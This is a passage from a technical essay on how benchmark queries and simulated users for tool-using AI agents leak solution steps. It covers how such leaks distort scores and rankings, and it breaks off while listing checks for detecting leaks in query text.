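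Human writers can produce queries that leave the steps out. *GTA* (2024), a benchmark for tool-using agents, has human-written queries with simple goals and implicit tool use. The project page calls them "step-implicit". But its developers set out to collect such queries, so the benchmark doesn't show how often ordinary users spell out what they want in detail.

### Simulated users who say too much

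In many benchmarks the agent talks to a simulated user, a second language model with private instructions that describe the user's identity, goals and knowledge. Wording the first request carefully helps little if the simulated user then reveals the remaining steps.

Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, studied this problem in the τ-Bench family. They had seven models play the user in 375 customer-service tasks, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent. Claude Opus 4.8 checked each conversation against criteria based on the user's instructions, including a rule to wait until the agent asks for specific information. Breaking this rule was the most common failure, with 480 cases, while the user strayed from its goal in 134. In one telecom task, the user starts by giving a name and phone number before the agent asks for either.

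Whether these details are a leak depends on when the user gives them. The agent needs them, so the user can harmlessly provide them when the agent asks. In the opening message they are a leak, because the agent could have asked for them and the correct outcome would have been the same.

Early disclosure had little effect on the success rate, which was about 4 percentage points lower on average when it occurred. But in successful conversations with early disclosure, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions. This would be expected if the leaks mainly saved a strong agent work it would otherwise have done correctly. The comparison is across different conversations, so the tasks may explain part of the difference, but the pattern held for all seven simulated users.

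A benchmark's score can therefore hide the problem. On the telecom tasks, the agent succeeded 94.7% of the time whether GPT-4.1-mini or Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user. However, GPT-4.1-mini met all the criteria in 74% of its conversations, while Sonnet met them all in only 47%. Not every missed criterion was a leak.

Jain and Sandhu distinguish three forms of early disclosure: volunteering a fact, reciting the private instructions and preempting the diagnosis. The last comes closest to leaking the solution path. In an invented example, a customer whose phone has no data connection abroad opens by saying that roaming is off, so the agent doesn't need to run the checks that would have found the cause. Jain and Sandhu do not report how common each form was.

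Real customers seem to reveal less at once than simulated ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and ran the same agent with 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. In the paper's illustration, a simulated user gives a full name, an email address, an order number and a date at once, while a person would say "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah".

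It's unclear how much of the gap comes from leaks, because the simulated users were also more polite and more patient with the agent's mistakes. Extra information also doesn't always help the agent. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, gave 4.8 identifiers (such as order numbers) per turn, compared with 2.6 for people, yet the agent did worse with it. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to UserLM-8B having struggled to follow complex role-playing instructions.

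Some newer benchmarks limit the information given to the simulated user so that it can reveal less. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) tests whether agents can infer a user's preferences, and its simulated user has no access to those preferences. In *MultiVerse* (2026), the simulated user has a goal and the details that the agent should ask for, with a median of one detail per task. It cannot give the agent information that the agent should look up with its tools. Human reviewers found no violations of the simulated user's guidelines in 97 of 100 conversations.

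*AppWorld-UL* (2026) removes some of the information from complete tasks and gives it to the simulated user as a list of questions and answers. When the agent asks something, the simulated user identifies the matching entries. The benchmark can then check automatically whether the agent asked for everything it needed, so it would detect an agent that succeeded without asking.

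## Why telling the generator to omit steps falls short

Developers mostly try to prevent leaks by telling the query generator to omit the steps. HardGen and MCP-Bench both do this. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) generates tasks for command-line agents using prompts that forbid revealing the algorithm, the approach or any code that solves the problem.

Such instructions probably help, but two problems limit them. First, the generator often has the solution in its prompt, and the solution can influence what it writes even when the prompt forbids revealing it. *SWE-Hub* (2026) describes an extreme case, a pipeline that plants bugs in software for agents to fix. The model that writes the bug report sees the code change that caused the bug. Undoing that change would fix the bug, so the model has to describe the symptoms without revealing the change. Second,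 if a grader accepts only one sequence of calls, the query has to lead the agent to that sequence, and the easiest way to do so is to describe it.

Four studies have measured how irrelevant or forbidden content in a prompt affects a model's writing. None of them tested a query generator.

### Influence from irrelevant words

In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named the effect semantic leakage. They wrote 109 prompts that each contain an irrelevant concept, and matched each with a prompt that omits it. Given "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o answered "school bus driver". For each pair, they measured which completion was closer in meaning to the concept. If the concept had no influence, the completion of the prompt containing it would be closer half the time. Across 13 GPT and Llama models, it was closer 61% to 86% of the time, depending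 on the model and the similarity measure. For one Llama model, two annotators who did not know the study's purpose gave a rate of 67%, compared with 71% to 77% from the automatic measures.

The study shows that a prompt's content spreads into the output. It doesn't show whether an instruction can stop this, because nobody told the models to keep yellow out of the answer.

### Forbidding a word

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested direct prohibitions on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The model answered 2,500 questions that have one-word answers, such as what the capital of France is. It answered each question 16 times under an instruction not to use the expected word.

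The model broke the rule more often when the forbidden word was a more natural answer. It gave the forbidden word in 5% of its answers when it would have given that word less than 20% of the time without the prohibition, and in 44% when it would have given it at least 80% of the time.

In most of the failures Rana studied, telling the model not to use a word reduced the word's probability too little or left it almost unchanged. A popular explanation for such failures is that naming a word makes the model more likely to produce it. Rana found such an increase in 27% of the 624 questions where the model's top answer broke the rule, but also in 13% of the other questions.

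The prohibition helped with the most natural words, cutting their use roughly in half. For the least natural words, it seems to have achieved nothing on average. It lowered the word's probability by 2 percentage points on 942 of these questions and raised it by 41 points on the other 62, an average rise of about 0.7 points. A ban on mentioning a step may likewise help most when the generator would otherwise have written the step down, though that is also where it fails most often.

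The 44% figure doesn't apply to query generators. Rana's model had to reply with one word, and the correct word was forbidden, so it had no good way to comply. A query generator can nearly always phrase a request differently. Rana suggests forbidding a category, such as "any cities", instead of naming the word, but did not test this. HardGen already forbids a category, "intermediate steps".

### What remains when the word is gone

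A model can avoid a word and still write about the concept it names. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) tested for this in Llama-3.1-8B, using 136 writing prompts on 17 concepts. For the concept of a white bear, for example, one prompt was to describe an arctic environment. They ran each prompt in five versions and scored how similar the outputs were to the concept.

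| Version of the prompt | Outputs analyzed | Outputs naming the concept | Mean similarity to the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of the concept | 408 | 10.0% | 0.275 |
| Asks for the concept | 408 | 48.3% | 0.395 |
| Forbids the concept by name | 375 | 0% | 0.284 |
| Forbids a description of the concept | 380 | 0% | 0.282 |
| Forbids something unrelated, such as flowers | 408 | 12.3% | 0.299 |

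In matched comparisons, forbidding the concept by name raised similarity by 0.012 over not mentioning it (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.021), a tenth of the rise from asking for the concept. Forbidding it by description instead of by name had about the same effect.

The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they appear. Before the analysis, Ramnauth and Scassellati removed outputs that named a forbidden concept, and the third row is missing 33 of the 408 outputs. If all 33 were removed for this reason, the model named a forbidden concept in 8% of its outputs, hardly less often than with no instruction.

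The cause of the small shift is also unclear. Outputs written under an unrelated ban were closer to the concept than outputs written under a ban on the concept itself, so any prohibition might change the writing in a way that raises the score. The removals complicate this comparison because outputs that named the concept stayed in the unrelated-ban group. However, they also stayed in the no-mention group, which should have hidden a rise, and a rise appeared anyway. Together, these results are weak evidence for a small effect.

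The individual examples are more suggestive than the average result. When Ramnauth and Scassellati told models not to mention self-harm, the models often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. A query generator would do much the same if it avoided the words "zip code" but asked the agent to "find the right postal area for each city".

### Guessing a secret from a story

*Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) gave models a secret word, such as "violin", and asked them to write a short story without mentioning or hinting at it. The same model then read two stories written with different secrets and picked the one that went with a given word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The experiment used 15 secret words and showed each pair of stories in both orders.

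No story contained its secret word. But one of the violin stories featured "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant", and most models could match secrets to stories well above chance.

| Model | Correct choices, told not to reveal the word | Correct choices, told to avoid all associations | Exact word guessed, told not to reveal it (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 |
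| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 |

The last column comes from a harder test, in which the reader had up to 20 guesses at the word and no list to choose from.

Telling the models not to reveal the word reduced leaks in most of them. Without that instruction, four of the five models that Holtzman and West studied in detail scored 97% to 100%. With it, Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet scored 20 to 27 points lower. Opus scored 78% either way. All five also leaked more when the secret was in the user's message than when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions.

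### How avoidance gives a secret away

When Holtzman and West gave the models a stronger instruction, to avoid any theme, image or word associated with the secret, six of the seven scored far below the 50% one might expect. As a reader, GPT-5.4 was wrong 91% of the time, which is as informative as being right 91% of the time, because anyone who knows the error rate can reverse its answers.

The low scores come from overcompensation. When the secret was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives at over ninety miles an hour. Almost any other story looks more patient, so a reader asked to find "patience" picks the other one.

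Most models struggled to exploit this. When Holtzman and West told readers to look for conspicuous absences, Opus rose from 25% to 60% and Grok from 30% to 70%, but the other four models stayed below 50%. Under the stronger instruction, readers named the exact secret word in only 2 of 210 trials, compared with 45 under the ordinary instruction.

Under the stronger instruction, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, though the secrets varied. When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. A reader could learn little from the hospital story alone, but could work out its secret by elimination after reading all 15.

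Something similar could happen in a large set of synthetic queries. Suppose a generator often adds small talk about the weather, but leaves it out when the solution uses a weather tool, to avoid the subject. An agent would not notice this from a single query, but a model trained on thousands of them could learn to call the weather tool when a query doesn't mention the weather. The deletion test would not detect this leak, because there is no phrase to delete.

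### Larger models may leak more

A better generator won't necessarily solve the problem. In the Llama family, Holtzman and West found no detectable leakage at 3 and 8 billion parameters, but the 70-billion-parameter model scored 84%. Gemma 3 scored 59% at 4 billion parameters and 83–84% at 12 and 27 billion. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models make better use of the system prompt and write more varied stories, so a secret has more chances to influence a choice between similar options.

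Holtzman and West usually had each model read its own stories. If they did so here too, the small models may have scored badly partly because they were poor readers, and a better reader might have found leaks in the same stories. GPT-5.4 also seems not to fit the size trend, since Opus could match its stories to their secrets only 43% of the time.

### From secret words to solution steps

Someone writing a story has to choose a setting, characters and a plot, and a secret can influence each choice. Someone writing a query has fewer choices to make, because the task determines most of the content.

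Short texts leaked little. When Holtzman and West asked for jokes, which averaged about 12 words, scores were between 46% and 55%. HardGen's goal-level ticket query also has 12 words, so short queries may leak less than stories do. However, the jokes leaked little partly because the models wrote almost nothing new. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. A query generator can't reuse text this way, since each query has to fit its own task.

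The essays were nearly as long as the stories, about 380 words against 450, but four of the five models scored near chance on them and only Llama leaked clearly, at 71%. How much freedom a model has in writing the text seems to matter more than the text's length. If so, MCP-Bench's chatty queries, with their invented jobs and worries, are at greater risk of leaking than a one-line request for tickets.

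Ordinary words also leaked less than distinctive ones. With 15 nouns drawn at random from a frequency list, such as "panel" and "processing", the four models that had scored 71% to 79% fell to between 60% and 70%. Many solution steps are similarly ordinary, such as searching a list or converting a unit.

Other differences suggest more leakage. A writer can easily leave out a violin that has nothing to do with the requested story, but a zip code lookup is part of buying the ticket, and the natural words for the task overlap with the words for its steps. The agent also chooses from a short list of tools, while a reader guessing the hidden word has to consider every English noun, so a hint too faint to identify "violin" might still be enough to pick one tool out of ten.

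This overlap makes it hard to tell where a leak came from. A generator that had never seen the trace might also mention zip codes because it knew something about the booking system. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having one model write queries for the same goals with and without the trace, then comparing how much the queries reveal. A limited search found no such experiment on a query generator.

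### The nearest evidence

The closest test comes from Hao and colleagues. They had models write 400 pairs of queries, with one query in each pair written using the advanced tool (HardGen's summary of the trace) and the other written without it, presumably from the trace itself. GPT-4o judged which query in each pair was harder, meaning which left larger gaps for the agent to fill.

| Query generator | Pairs in which the query written from the summary was harder |
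|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, used in HardGen | 223 of 400 (56%) |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 241 of 400 (60%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 275 of 400 (69%) |

Human annotation by three of the researchers gave similar figures. For the model that HardGen uses, the summary made the query harder only slightly more often than not. The summary's advantage grew with model size, perhaps because larger models let more of a visible trace into their writing, or perhaps just because they write better summaries. A harder query does not necessarily have fewer leaks, since it could also be vaguer.

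Research on tutoring gives some reason for optimism, because what a tutor must withhold is also closely tied to the topic. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026), a judge model found leaks in at most 5% of teacher models' replies to a student model. Teachers that had not seen the answer or the solution consistently leaked less than those that had. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) reports that, in most languages, tutors told to withhold the final answer almost never stated it word for word. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026), one model wrote hints for questions about images after seeing the answers, and a second model checked them. At the end, only 2.6% of the hints still failed the checks, which also covered faults other than leaks.

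These low rates are evidence that models don't always reveal what they have read. But a final answer is short and easy to recognize. A math hint can pass a check for the answer and still describe the next step, as hints are meant to do. A query that described the next step would leak part of the solution path.

In agent benchmarks, simulated users often volunteered information despite an explicit instruction to wait. Jain and Sandhu found that how well a model followed this rule was almost unrelated to how well it followed the others (a correlation of 0.07, though across only seven models). A developer can't safely assume that a model that follows other instructions well will also withhold information when told to. These results may not fully apply to query generators, though, because they have to hide a method, and the simulated users were revealing facts.

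### When only one trace counts

Even a generator that never revealed a step it was told to omit would face pressure from the grader. HardGen requires an exact match with the reference both when building the dataset and when rewarding a model in training. What follows is an inference from this rule that nobody seems to have tested.

In HardGen's file search, the reference call is `find`. An agent that listed each folder in turn would give the user the same information but get no credit. The query's wording steers the agent towards `find`, while simply asking what files there were would not favor either method.

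Suppose four equally good traces solve a goal-level query, and an agent picks one at random. The user is satisfied every time, but the agent matches the reference only 25% of the time. HardGen's training makes 16 attempts at each query, so on average only 4 would earn a reward, even though all 16 are equally good. To single out the reference, the query needs another log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. If the user doesn't care which trace the agent follows, the words that supply those bits count as a leak under the deletion test. Exact matching can therefore require some leaks for the grade to be meaningful.

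HardGen's figures fit this account. Its solver reached 89% correctness with a hint, the advanced tool's description. Without the hint, every solver that Hao and colleagues tried stayed below 32%, and attempts after the second added less than a percentage point. They conclude that models need the description to reason properly about hard queries. Many of the queries may also not contain enough information to determine the trace. The finished dataset, as they describe it, contains the queries, original tools, reasoning and calls, but apparently not the hint. A model trained on it would then have to match a reference that its query doesn't fully specify.

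The way HardGen samples traces probably makes this worse. Once a trace has reached its target tool, the sampler picks any further tools at random from those it can legally call. These extra calls may be unrelated to the goal of the rest of the trace, in which case the query must ask for their results separately to give the solver a reason to make them. This could be why the user in the file example asks for the working directory.

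This pressure works even if nobody wants explicit queries. Developers who compare two versions of a generator prompt will prefer the one that yields more usable tasks, and under exact matching that may well be the one that describes more of the steps. A stricter ban on mentioning steps would then look like a failure, because more traces would go unmatched and be discarded.

A grader that checks the final state, as those in the τ-Bench family mostly do, removes this particular pressure. The query then has to determine only what the user should end up with, and all four traces in the example would earn full credit.

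## What leaks do to scores and rankings

When some of a benchmark's queries leak the solution path, its score counts successes that required planning together with those that didn't, even if the grader checks only the final state.

### Which abilities a leak bypasses

Completing a task with tools takes several abilities, and a leak usually removes the need for only one or two of them. The table shows this for the two leaking versions of the ticket query.

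| Ability | Example in the ticket task | Query describes the lookup | Query names the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out the steps | Noticing that the purchase needs zip codes | Bypassed | Bypassed |
| Choosing tools | Finding the tool that returns a zip code | Tested, but easier | Bypassed |
| Filling in parameters | Giving the two codes in the right order | Tested | Tested |
| Executing | Making valid calls and using the results | Tested | Tested |
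| Recovering from errors | Coping with a lookup that fails | Tested | Tested |

A leaking task can therefore still be a fair test of parameters, execution and recovery, but models seem to differ more in planning. When Wang and colleagues ran 20 models on MCP-Bench in 2025, GPT-5 came first and Llama 3.1 8B last. GPT-5's calls fit the tools' parameter schemas 99.3% of the time, and Llama's did 89.4% of the time. For dependency awareness, which is how well an agent handles tools that need each other's outputs, GPT-5 scored 0.649 out of 1 and Llama scored 0.221. *PSE* (2026), which splits tool use into planning, selection and execution and compares models in each role, also found that planning was the main bottleneck.

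*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) grades plans instead of finished tasks. In one setting, a model had to write a complete plan from the request. In another, it was given the steps taken so far and their results, and had to choose the next one to three steps. Scores for the 12 models ranged from 8.4% to 74.5% on complete plans, but only from 38.8% to 80.1% on next steps. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 10 points on complete plans and by 0.1 points on next steps, where Gemini 3 Pro overtook both. Seeing part of the path may have narrowed the gaps between models, though choosing the next step is also a smaller job, and the two settings used different sets of tasks.

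Leaks that point to tools can matter as much as leaks that reveal steps. When Sun and colleagues added two to ten irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones, GPT-5's rate of correct complete plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%. A query that paraphrases the right tool's description would presumably prevent some of those errors. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, 2025) gave agents 527 tools to search and found that nearly half of all failures came from not retrieving the right tool. *MCP-Flow* (2025) describes a data generator that discards instructions too similar to the tool descriptions because they make tool selection trivial.

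### The score as a mixture

If s is the share of tasks that leak, h the pass rate on tasks with hidden steps and l the pass rate on leaking tasks, then

observed pass rate = (1 − s) × h + s × l

This equals h + s × (l − h), so the leaks add s × (l − h) to the score. This amount differs between models, so leaks can change a ranking. In the invented example below, 40% of the tasks leak.

| Model | Hidden steps | Leaking | Observed score |
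|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 80% | 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 80 = 50% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48% |

Agent A ranks first, although agent B is better when it has to find the steps itself. A is good at following instructions, and the benchmark contains enough of them for this to outweigh A's weaker planning.

Whether A or B ranks higher depends on s, the share of tasks that leak. A scores 30 + 50s and B scores 40 + 20s, so they tie when a third of the tasks leak. An ordinary solvability filter could push a benchmark past that point. In the earlier made-up example, filtering raised the share from 30% to 44%. At 30%, B would lead by 46% to 45%. At 44%, A would lead by 52% to about 49%, if the pass rates within each group stayed the same. If the developers later cut the share to 10%, A would drop to 35% and might look as if it had got worse.

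Leaks can reverse the ranking of two models only if one does better on tasks that leak the solution path and the other does better on tasks that don't. If one model is better on both kinds of task, leaks can change the size of its lead but can't put the other model ahead, whatever share of tasks leak.

This is hard to notice on a small benchmark. With 104 tasks, the number in MCP-Bench, A's lead would be about two tasks, and B's 10-point advantage on hidden tasks would also be uncertain. If the two models' results are treated as independent, the benchmark would need about 180 hidden tasks, or 300 tasks in all, for that advantage to be twice its standard error.

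The difference l − h also isn't necessarily the effect of the leaks, because leaking tasks may be easier or harder for other reasons, such as having fewer steps. The formula holds either way, but it can't show what the agents would have scored on the same tasks without the leaks.

### When leaks help, and when they don't

A leak does little to help an agent that would have found the step anyway. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) reports a similar pattern for hints in tool documentation about the form of the data each tool returns. Three agents attempted 119 tasks with and without these hints.

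| Agent | Success without hints | Success with hints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.5% | 99.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 66.4% | 89.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 16.0% | 55.5% |

The order stayed the same, but Qwen's lead over Nemotron fell from 81.5 points to 43.7. Qwen had almost no room to improve, so the result doesn't show that hints are useless to strong models in general. The hints were in the documentation, where a developer might reasonably put them, and described results rather than steps.

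Strong models do use hints on harder problems. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) includes a trial set of 255 puzzles written by people, 40 of which came with hints. Removing the hints lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score on those 40 puzzles by 10.5 points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 15. Nearly all of the loss was on puzzles with at least two hints. Since only 16% of the puzzles had hints, this works out to a boost of about 1.6 and 2.4 points on the whole set. That distortion is small, but it differs between the two models. An accidental leak in an agent benchmark query might help less, because these puzzles don't involve tools and their writers meant the hints to help.

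More guidance doesn't reliably raise success when agents act in software. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) compares detailed and concise instructions for agents that operate graphical interfaces. Across 1,859 matched pairs of runs, the agents succeeded 639 times with detailed instructions and 655 times with concise ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.9 percentage points in favor of detailed instructions to 3.7 in favor of concise ones, so any average benefit from the detail was small. The outcome differed in 442 pairs, so the benefit could still have been large on some tasks. However, an agent can also succeed once and fail once on identical instructions.

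Guidance can lower a score if it sends the agent the wrong way. *The Default Trap* (2026) tested agents on customer-service and other tasks with no plan or with one of two plans for what information to look up first. In one group of retail tasks, the choice of plan almost completely determined the first lookup, even though having a plan did not raise success, which was 80.0% without a plan and 77.8% or 75.6% with one. Across nine combinations of tasks and models, adding a plan changed success by between −19.4 and +8.3 points, and many of the changes were too small to distinguish from zero. These plans set priorities and did not come from a reference trace, so a leak of the correct path should do less harm.

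The advice in MCP-Bench's portfolio query to keep scaling the matrix could lower the score of an agent that follows it. If the determinant were zero, that agent could waste its 20 rounds on scaling, while one that ignored the advice might finish the task. Developers would then see a low score and might conclude that the first agent was bad at planning, when it had done what the user said.

An agent's calls may get worse even when its success rate rises. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun et al., 2026) checked whether each call in a sequence could run at that point. Agents that followed an unverified plan often had higher final success than agents without one, but far fewer of their sequences were executable throughout. A leaked path might have the same effect if the query generator got a detail wrong. The agent would reach the goal after some failed calls, and a benchmark that reported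 only final success would not show those failures.

Leaking more steps may not always raise a score. *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran* (2026) varied the level of detail in instructions for simulated robots doing household tasks, from "clean the shoes" to detailed steps, and reported a U-shaped effect.

### Comparing easy and hard sets

To measure how much harder a task becomes when the agent has to find the steps itself, developers can compare scores on an easy set, whose queries state the steps, with scores on a hard set, whose queries are supposed to hide them. Leaks in the hard set make the difference in scores look too small.

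Suppose an agent passes 85% of easy tasks and would pass 45% of hard tasks if none of them leaked their steps. The true gap is 40 points. If 40% of the hard tasks leak and the agent does as well on those as on the easy ones, it passes 61% of the hard set, and the gap shrinks to 24 points. Under this assumption, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by the share of hard tasks that don't leak. A developer who didn't know about the leaks would conclude that the agent plans fairly well.

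Leaks may affect longer tasks more because each step is another opportunity for a leak. If each step had an independent 10% chance of appearing in the query, 27% of three-step tasks and 65% of ten-step tasks would reveal at least one step. A single revealed step is a smaller part of the path in a longer task, so it may help the agent less. But if it is the step that agents find hard, long tasks could look easier on the benchmark than they are.

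### Solutions inside software issues

The best-known measurements of leaked solutions come from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real GitHub issues. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined 251 fixes that had passed all the tests, produced by SWE-agent running on GPT-4, a leading system at the time. In 82 cases (33%), the issue report or its comments already outlined the solution. Another 78 fixes (31%) were wrong, incomplete or in an unrelated part of the code, and had passed only because the tests were weak.

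The paper reports that the agent's success rate falls from 12.47% to 3.97% once leaks and weak-test cases are removed, so only part of that fall comes from leaks. The 12.47% counts 286 of the benchmark's 2,294 issues as solved, but test logs confirmed only 251 of those fixes, or 10.9% of all issues. Subtracting the leaks alone gives 7.4%, and subtracting the weak-test cases as well gives 3.97%. (The paper also gives 5.49%, which matches subtracting both groups from 286 instead of 251.) The fall from 10.9% to 7.4% is an upper limit for the effect of the leaks on these fixes, because the agent might have solved some of the issues without them.

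These rates are out of date, since current agents solve far more issues than GPT-4 did. The study also can't provide the value of s in the mixture formula, because it looked for leaks among the fixes that passed. If leaks help, leaking issues should be more common among those fixes than in the benchmark as a whole.

SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 issues that developers had reviewed, still contains leaked solutions. Aleithan and colleagues found them behind 37 of the 112 fixes that passed there, again 33%, although *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) credits the subset with addressing leaked solutions and weak tests. The reviewers were looking for vague descriptions and unfair tests, so they were probably no more likely than the people who inspected MCP-Bench's tasks to reject an issue for being too helpful.

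Leaks get into human-written issues and synthetic queries in different ways. Someone who reports a bug may already have found the fix and include it to save the maintainers work. Aleithan and colleagues print one issue that contains the exact code needed, which an agent could copy. A query generator is given the trace or the tools, so it is more likely to leak the method than the finished answer. The 33% is therefore good evidence that leaks can get into a respected benchmark, but a poor estimate of how often synthetic queries leak.

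### Rewriting issues as real requests

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 381 issues from SWE-bench Verified and a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, to resemble what developers type to coding agents. Most real requests only state the problem, sometimes with a little context. The correct fixes and tests stayed the same. All seven models scored 4.0 to 8.0 points lower on the rewritten issues, with an average drop of 6.4.

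The ranking changed as well. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, passing Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Model | Original issue | Realistic request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% |

The rank swap between MiMo and Qwen is not very convincing. Kim and colleagues report a statistically significant shift of 3.7 points between them, but the averages in the table imply a shift of only 1.5 points, and MiMo ends up half a point ahead of Qwen.

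The rewriting removed necessary information along with any hints, so the 6.4 points don't measure how much leaks help. When Kim and colleagues removed one type of information at a time from bug reports, removing the description of the desired behavior lowered scores the most, by an average of 8.0 points across four models. That description usually helps define the correct outcome, so by the deletion test it belongs in the query.

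Instructions for reproducing the bug are closer to a leak, because they save the agent a step of its investigation and the tests accept the same fix without them. Removing them made no consistent difference to scores, presumably because the agents could reproduce most bugs on their own. Removing details of the software environment made no consistent difference either. The experiment had no separate category for suggested fixes, the kind of leak that Aleithan and colleagues counted, so their effect remains unknown.

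Rewriting a formal software issue in a casual tone while keeping all its information produced no significant change in any of eight comparisons. This suggests that the contractions and hesitation in MCP-Bench's fuzzed queries add little difficulty, and that any increase comes from the steps and names that fuzzing removes. But software issues differ from tool-use queries, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison on MCP-Bench.

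An earlier study by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025), also rewrote issues in the style of real developers. Kim and colleagues object that it changed several properties of each issue at once, making it hard to tell which ones affected the scores.

### Does MCP-Bench reward the generator's path?

Leaks can also affect a score through the grader. MCP-Bench gives its judge the detailed task and the dependency analysis, neither of which the agent receives. In the dependency analysis, the task generator recorded how the tools should feed into one another. By default, the judge is o4-mini, the same model that wrote the tasks.

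Wang and colleagues have the judge rate six things: how much of the task the agent completed, how well tool results support its claims, whether it chose appropriate tools, whether it set the right parameters, how well it handled dependencies, and how efficiently it worked. The published overall scores match a simple average of four groups. Three groups contain two ratings each, and the fourth contains automatic checks on whether the tool calls were valid. Each rating therefore counts for an eighth of the total.

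Several details could favor an agent that follows the generator's path. The prompt tells the judge to refer to the dependency analysis when scoring dependencies and efficiency. A tool counts as perfect only if it is the "OPTIMAL choice" and not merely one that works, and a judge given the generator's analysis may well consider the generator's tools optimal. The detailed task may also list steps as requirements. An agent that added up the portfolio weights without a dot product could then lose points despite a correct answer.

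The rule on efficiency could matter even more. In the prompt's example, an agent completes part of a task correctly but makes one redundant call, and that part counts as 0% perfect. An agent that gets the path from the query can avoid the redundant calls it would make if it had to explore and hit a dead end before finding the path. So a leak could raise an agent's score on tasks it would have completed anyway.

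If following the suggested path raised an agent's dependency and efficiency ratings by 0.1 each, its overall score would rise by 0.025. In the 2025 results, the third and sixth models were only 0.014 apart. However, every agent gets the same queries, so the order would change only if some agents followed the path more closely than others.

As a safeguard, the prompt also tells the judge to score planning by the proportion of dependencies the agent handled correctly, not by "exact conformance to the dependency analysis". A judge that followed this instruction would give full marks for a different but sound order of calls. If the agent used another method, though, the judge might still have trouble recognizing dependencies that are missing from the analysis.

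The grading probably favors the generator's path to some degree, but this is an inference from the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested whether people agreed with the judge's scores, and average agreement was 1.43 on a scale from 0 (disagree) to 2 (fully agree). They did not report separate results for agents that took a different path. Grading the same traces with and without the dependency analysis would be a fairly easy way to test for this bias.

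In the study of graphical interfaces, detailed instructions raised coverage of the prescribed path by 3.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.6) but didn't clearly affect success. A grader that rewarded coverage would therefore have given higher scores without clear evidence of more success. However, a judge with a reference plan can still accept other valid plans. Sun and colleagues' rubric doesn't treat departing from the reference as a logic error in itself, and their judge agreed with people on 92.6% of 54 valid plans that differed from the reference.

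Other benchmarks grade results rather than steps. Mo's judge checks the outcome of a task and allows several valid paths, and MCP-Atlas, another tool-use benchmark, grades the agent's answer. This stops the grader from giving extra credit for the expected steps, but an agent that reads those steps in the query will still find the answer more easily.

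## Checks on the text of a query

Developers can look for leaks before they run any agents by comparing the query with the tool documentation and the reference trace. The table lists five ways to do this, from the least demanding to the most.

| Check | Input | Output | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name matching | Query, names of tools and servers | Matching words | Misses paraphrases, flags ordinary words |
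| Word overlap or embedding similarity | Query, tool descriptions | A similarity score for each tool | Misses the order of steps, flags goals that resemble a tool |
| Language-model judge | Query, tool documentation, reference trace, grading rule | Suspect phrases with reasons | Flags legitimate requirements |
| Blind prediction | Query, bare statement of the goal, tool documentation | Difference in prediction accuracy | Depends on the predictor and on how the goal is stated |
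| Second person | Query and tool documentation, then the trace | A marked-up query | Slow, varies between reviewers |

### Matching names

A short script can search each query for the names of tools and servers. Whole names rarely turn up, since hardly anyone would write "get_zipcode" in a request. Splitting the names into words finds more matches, but not necessarily the leaks. In Hao and colleagues' original wording, the easy ticket query asks the agent to "check the zip code" of each city and then purchase air tickets. The script would give this query and the hard one the same result, although only the easy one leaks. It would flag "tickets", from buy_tickets, in both, but miss "zip code" because get_zipcode splits into "get" and "zipcode".

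Ignoring spaces would fix this case, but it wouldn't help if the query said "postal area" instead. The check also raises false alarms when a tool's name is an ordinary word, such as "sum" or "rank" in MCP-Bench. It is still worth running because it takes almost no effort, and a full tool name in a query is usually a leak.

### Comparing queries with tool descriptions

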